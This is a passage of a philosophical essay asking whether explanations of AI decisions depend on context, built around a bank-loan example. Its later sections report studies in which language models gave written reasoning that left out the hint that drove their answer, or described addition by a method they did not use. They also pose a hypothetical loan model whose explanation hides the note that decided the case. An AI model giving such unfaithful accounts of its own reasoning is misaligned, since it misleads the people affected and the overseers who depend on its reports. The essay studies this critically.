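He may also have wanted advice. If he takes a job elsewhere that pays 45,000, his years in the job fall to zero, his score drops to 30, and the bank refuses him again. The explanation was faithful because it described what the system would do if only his income changed, but it didn't tell him what would happen if he changed jobs to earn that income.

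Understanding depends on context in a more limited way. If the man understands the system, he can work out that 2,000 more income and 3,000 less debt would also get him the loan. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a bank customer who learns this kind of thing alone, by trying different figures on a website, and discovers that several small changes may work better than one large one. She has to know how to query such a tool, which she presumably learned from other people. Her background therefore affects whether she can learn from the website, but only the system's behaviour determines whether her predictions are right.

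Acceptance is the most social of the five. The man may accept the explanation because he trusts the bank, or reject it because his friends have had bad experiences there, and neither reason concerns the explanation's accuracy. *Evaluating Explainability*, a 2026 framework for AI in medical imaging, already keeps such matters apart by assessing the plausibility and fidelity of explanations as separate criteria, alongside consistency and usefulness.

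### The argument for context

Buschmeier and colleagues conclude that an account of how people understand XAI explanations "without context is insufficient". They don't set out a step-by-step argument for this, but other writers supply premises that would support it:

1. Context determines which question a request for an explanation poses.
2. A good explanation lets an audience draw the conclusions it needs for some purpose, and context supplies the audience and the purpose.
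3. Explaining is a form of communication, and it can succeed without revealing how the system works.
4. Some outputs have causes in society, outside the system.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended the premise about questions in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, he held that explanations answer why-questions containing a contrast of the kind Miller describes, and he called the set of alternatives the contrast class. Suppose the man's brother has the same income and debts but has spent six years in his job, so he scores 55 and gets his loan. If the man asks why the bank refused him and not his brother, the answer is his brother's two extra years in the job. It can't be the man's income, because they earn the same.

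Van Fraassen thought that context determines what kind of answer is relevant. A man refused by a bank may want to know what caused the refusal, or what purpose the bank has in refusing people like him. Van Fraassen therefore described explanation as "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context".

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, apply a similar idea to medical AI. They define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience information that lets them draw the inferences about the system needed for a given purpose. Whether the bank's system is explainable therefore depends on the audience and the purpose. The purpose need not be the audience's own. For example, a regulator may insist that the man be able to contest the refusal, even if he only wants the money.

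Nyrup and Robinson mention a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers found that doctors weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same regardless. The doctors wanted to know what data the tool used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. A detailed account of how the tool reached each warning would not have helped them much.

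In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (2023), the sociologist Elena Esposito draws on Niklas Luhmann, who held that people never share their thoughts but only respond to what others communicate. A colleague who explains why she left a meeting early reformulates what she did so that others can make sense of it, without showing them what happened in her brain. They can then ask more or object. Esposito argues that machines can also explain their decisions afterward, with information that will usually differ from the information they used to decide. This would remove the supposed trade-off between how well a system performs and how well people can understand it, because the explaining happens separately from the deciding.

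Smart and Kasirzadeh defend the premise about social causes with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance that only one student will get an A, and Mary gets it. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" doesn't fully explain her grade, because several students could have done that. She got the A because her final was the best and the teacher had allowed only one. Similarly, suppose the bank can afford a hundred loans a month and sets the pass mark so that exactly a hundred applicants reach it. The man needs 5,000 dollars more only because of how well the other applicants scored.

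The main example used to argue that explanations of AI depend on their social context is a widely used American hospital algorithm. It predicted which patients needed extra care, using the past cost of their treatment as a stand-in for their need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost an average of $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because of unequal access to care. Black patients therefore had to be considerably sicker before the algorithm referred them. An explanation confined to the model would correctly attribute a patient's low score to low past costs. It wouldn't show why those costs were low, so a doctor could easily infer that the patient was healthy.

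### The argument against context

Van Fraassen was arguing against a tradition that began with Carl Hempel. In a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim, Hempel proposed that a scientific explanation is a valid deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. The thing to be explained is its conclusion. The refusal nearly fits this pattern:

- The system refuses every applicant who scores below 50.
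- The man's income, debts and years in his job give him a score of 45.
- Therefore, the system refuses the man.

The deduction is valid whether the applicant or an auditor reads it. Hempel accepted that only some readers would find an explanation illuminating, but he thought a theory of explanation should describe what doesn't vary with the reader.

Hempel's model has well-known faults. The bank's rule isn't a law of nature, since the bank could change it, and many useful generalisations in biology and economics have exceptions. More seriously, the model allows effects to explain their causes. Anyone who knows the man's score is 45, along with his income and years in the job, can deduce that he owes 15,000 dollars, even though his score didn't cause the debt.

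The standard example of this fault is a flagpole, whose height explains the length of its shadow although either can be calculated from the other. Van Fraassen replied with a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length. He concluded that the direction of an explanation depends on what interests people. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon answered in 1987 that the builder's desire for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height.

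I think their answer is right. In the loan example, the man's score rises if he pays off some of his debts, but his debts don't change if a clerk types a higher score into his record. This asymmetry doesn't depend on what anyone wants to know, so a causal account of explanation can repair Hempel's model without referring to the audience.

Kitcher and Salmon also objected that van Fraassen puts no limit on what can count as relevant. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen could reply that modern science rules this out. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his theory gives little guidance when scientists accept a model but disagree about whether it explains something.

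Nyrup and Robinson face the same objection and accept part of it. They imagine a coma patient's relatives who believe in astrology and want to know why an AI system predicts that he won't recover. An astrological explanation could be good if its only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about his illness. Nyrup and Robinson reply that this is almost never the only purpose, since doctors also owe relatives the truth. They compare "good explanation" with "big". A length of 18 centimetres is big for an insect and small for a human, but once people have agreed on the comparison, they can use a ruler to check whether something is big.

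The encyclopedia distinguishes between interests affecting what people want explained and interests affecting whether an answer explains it. A theory like Hempel's can allow for the first. It would be threatened by a demonstration that, once people have fully specified what they want explained, their interests still determine whether a given answer explains it. The example of the two brothers doesn't demonstrate this, because when the man adds "and not my brother", he asks a new question, and the formula determines the answer to it. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) calls the contextual view of language behind van Fraassen's theory "enticing" but argues against the idea that context fixes both the relevant kind of answer and the contrast.

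### Testing an explanation by changing the model

Mechanistic interpretability comes closest to putting the context-free ideal into practice in AI, because its researchers test their ideas about a neural network's inner structures by altering parts of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder to explain what each kind of test can establish. Evidence at one level of the ladder doesn't justify claims at a higher one.

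Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network, and researchers notice that a certain pattern of internal activity is strong whenever the network refuses someone. This is only an association, since something earlier in the network may cause both the pattern and the refusals. The researchers then suppress the pattern in a thousand test applications, and refusals fall, so they know that the pattern affects refusals, at least for applications like those. But that average doesn't answer the question at the top of the ladder, which is whether suppressing the pattern would have changed the decision on *this* man's application.

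According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers often report evidence from a lower level in the language of a higher one. A common method uses a second program to write a description of each internal feature, such as "short time in job", and checks whether the description predicts when the feature is active. This tests for an association but doesn't show what the feature does. Similarly, showing that a group of components affects a behaviour on the prompts tested doesn't show that it is the only mechanism or that it will have the same effect on new prompts.

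Even good tests may not settle which of several explanations is correct. If the older people in the test applications have also spent longer in their jobs, suppressing the pattern can't show whether the network responds to age or to time in the job. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available tests can't distinguish. They conclude that what an interpreter can discover depends on the interactions available, and give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them shows no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

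What researchers can identify depends on the test they use, but this doesn't make the finding a social construction. A filing is magnetised before anyone tests it with a magnet, and two researchers with opposite views of the bank will see the same filing move. To separate age from time in the job, researchers need applications in which one varies without the other, and agreeing on a name for the pattern wouldn't help.

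Context enters this research at two other points, when researchers label what they find and when they choose what to investigate. In labeling, Joshi and colleagues warn, researchers may project human concepts onto structures that don't match any. In choosing what to investigate, some interpretability researchers have recently moved to what they call pragmatic interpretability, which judges a method by whether it improves results on a measurable task rather than by whether it explains the model. Joshi and colleagues, who count Nyrup and Robinson among the precursors of this approach, accept that purposes differ but ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to know, because otherwise no one can tell whether the evidence supports the answer.

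### When people accept a wrong explanation

Several lines of evidence show that people's acceptance of an explanation is not a good guide to its accuracy, so the distinction between the two matters in practice.

An empty reason can satisfy people when little is at stake. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60 per cent agreed with no reason given, 94 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93 per cent agreed when it was the empty "because I have to make copies". When the request was for twenty pages, only 24 per cent agreed, whether they heard the empty reason or none.

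Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They had 30 people use a program that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference, and the result may not hold for loans, where more is at stake than a meal. The bank's equivalent of an empty explanation would be "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria", which would be true but would give the man no new information.

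Experts can make the same mistake with pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods of making saliency maps by replacing a network's learned values with random numbers. Some methods then produced very different maps, as they should. Others produced much the same map as before, so their maps couldn't have shown what the network had learned. These maps looked convincing partly because they traced the outlines of objects, which a simple edge-detecting program can do without a network.

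The methods of 2025 had a similar weakness. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that machine-written descriptions of a network's features can score highly even when the network is random. A high score may therefore be weak evidence of what a trained network has learned.

A language model can explain itself in fluent sentences, which makes its explanations especially easy to accept. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that included it,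 so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The same test would work at the bank. Suppose a language model reads loan applications, and the man's file contains a note from a branch manager recommending refusal. The model refuses him and explains the decision in a sensible paragraph about his debts. If the bank removes the note, runs the model again, and it accepts him, then the note affected the decision and the paragraph left it out. The man couldn't have discovered this by questioning the model about his debts, however well the conversation went. Models have changed a great deal since early 2025, and newer ones may leave out less, but a bank would still have to test its own model to find out.

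In another 2025 study from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum's rough size, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition from text people had written, and learned to do addition separately. If so, the explanation came from a shared human practice. Almost anyone would accept it, although it did not describe how the model got the answer.

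An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a network recognises a disease partly from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, a faithful explanation will point to the mark. Doctors will find that explanation implausible, even though it is the one they most need to see. *Evaluating Explainability* assesses plausibility before fidelity, so a hospital that stopped at the first failure might discard it.

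Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that explainers can choose explanations that serve their own interests. A bank that wants to avoid complaints, for example, could make an unjustifiable refusal look reasonable by attributing it to an applicant's postcode when the postcode was standing in for his race. They recommend explanations that let people argue about whether a decision is justified. This is a good reason to make explanations interactive, but people need accurate information to argue effectively.

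### Which version of the thesis survives

Context does determine the question, but this supports only a modest conclusion. The man's interests determine whether he asks about himself or his brother, but the answer to either question depends on how the system behaves. Van Fraassen's stronger claim, that context also determines without limit what counts as relevant, fails because it can't explain why the man's debts affect his score but not the reverse.

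Nyrup and Robinson's premise that an explanation should be judged by its purpose holds, and it leaves more room for accuracy than its critics suggest. A man turned down by a bank's AI system might want to apply elsewhere, complain to a regulator or find out whether the bank discriminates. False information about the system would serve none of these purposes, although it might comfort him or make him stop asking. In practice, an explanation usually has to be faithful to the system to serve its purpose.

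Esposito is right that explaining a system's decision doesn't require looking inside the system. A program can find the counterfactual about the man's income by entering different figures. But her standard for success is too weak, because she counts an explanation as successful if the other party understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate". If the language model's explanation attributes the decision to the man's debts when the manager's note was decisive, he can do all three and still be arguing about the wrong thing. Esposito acknowledges that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use a system's results well, but this explanation fails before he uses any results.

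The premise about social causes is also true, and it means that an explanation confined to the model can leave out what matters most, as it did for the hospital algorithm. But it doesn't follow that the right explanation varies with the audience. Black patients in America had poorer access to care regardless of who asked for an explanation, and even while the people who used the algorithm were unaware of it.

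The moderate form of Buschmeier and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds. To judge whether an explanation is good for the man who was refused a loan, we need to know what he wants to find out, what he already knows and what he needs the answer for, but anyone with access to the system can check whether the explanation is true of it without knowing these things. The strong version, that understanding is whatever the parties come to agree on, fails even in this simple case. The man and the bank's program could agree that a better-paid job would get him the loan, even though the system would refuse him again.

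Social context can affect even the facts about a system by changing the system. Suppose the bank gives everyone counterfactual explanations, and applicants learn that time in a job counts. Many of them stay in jobs they would have left, so time in a job no longer distinguishes reliable borrowers from the rest, and the bank retrains its system on the new data. "You would have been accepted with 5,000 more" is still true of the system that refused the man, but it may already be out of date as advice about his next application, partly because so many applicants understood explanations like it and acted on them.
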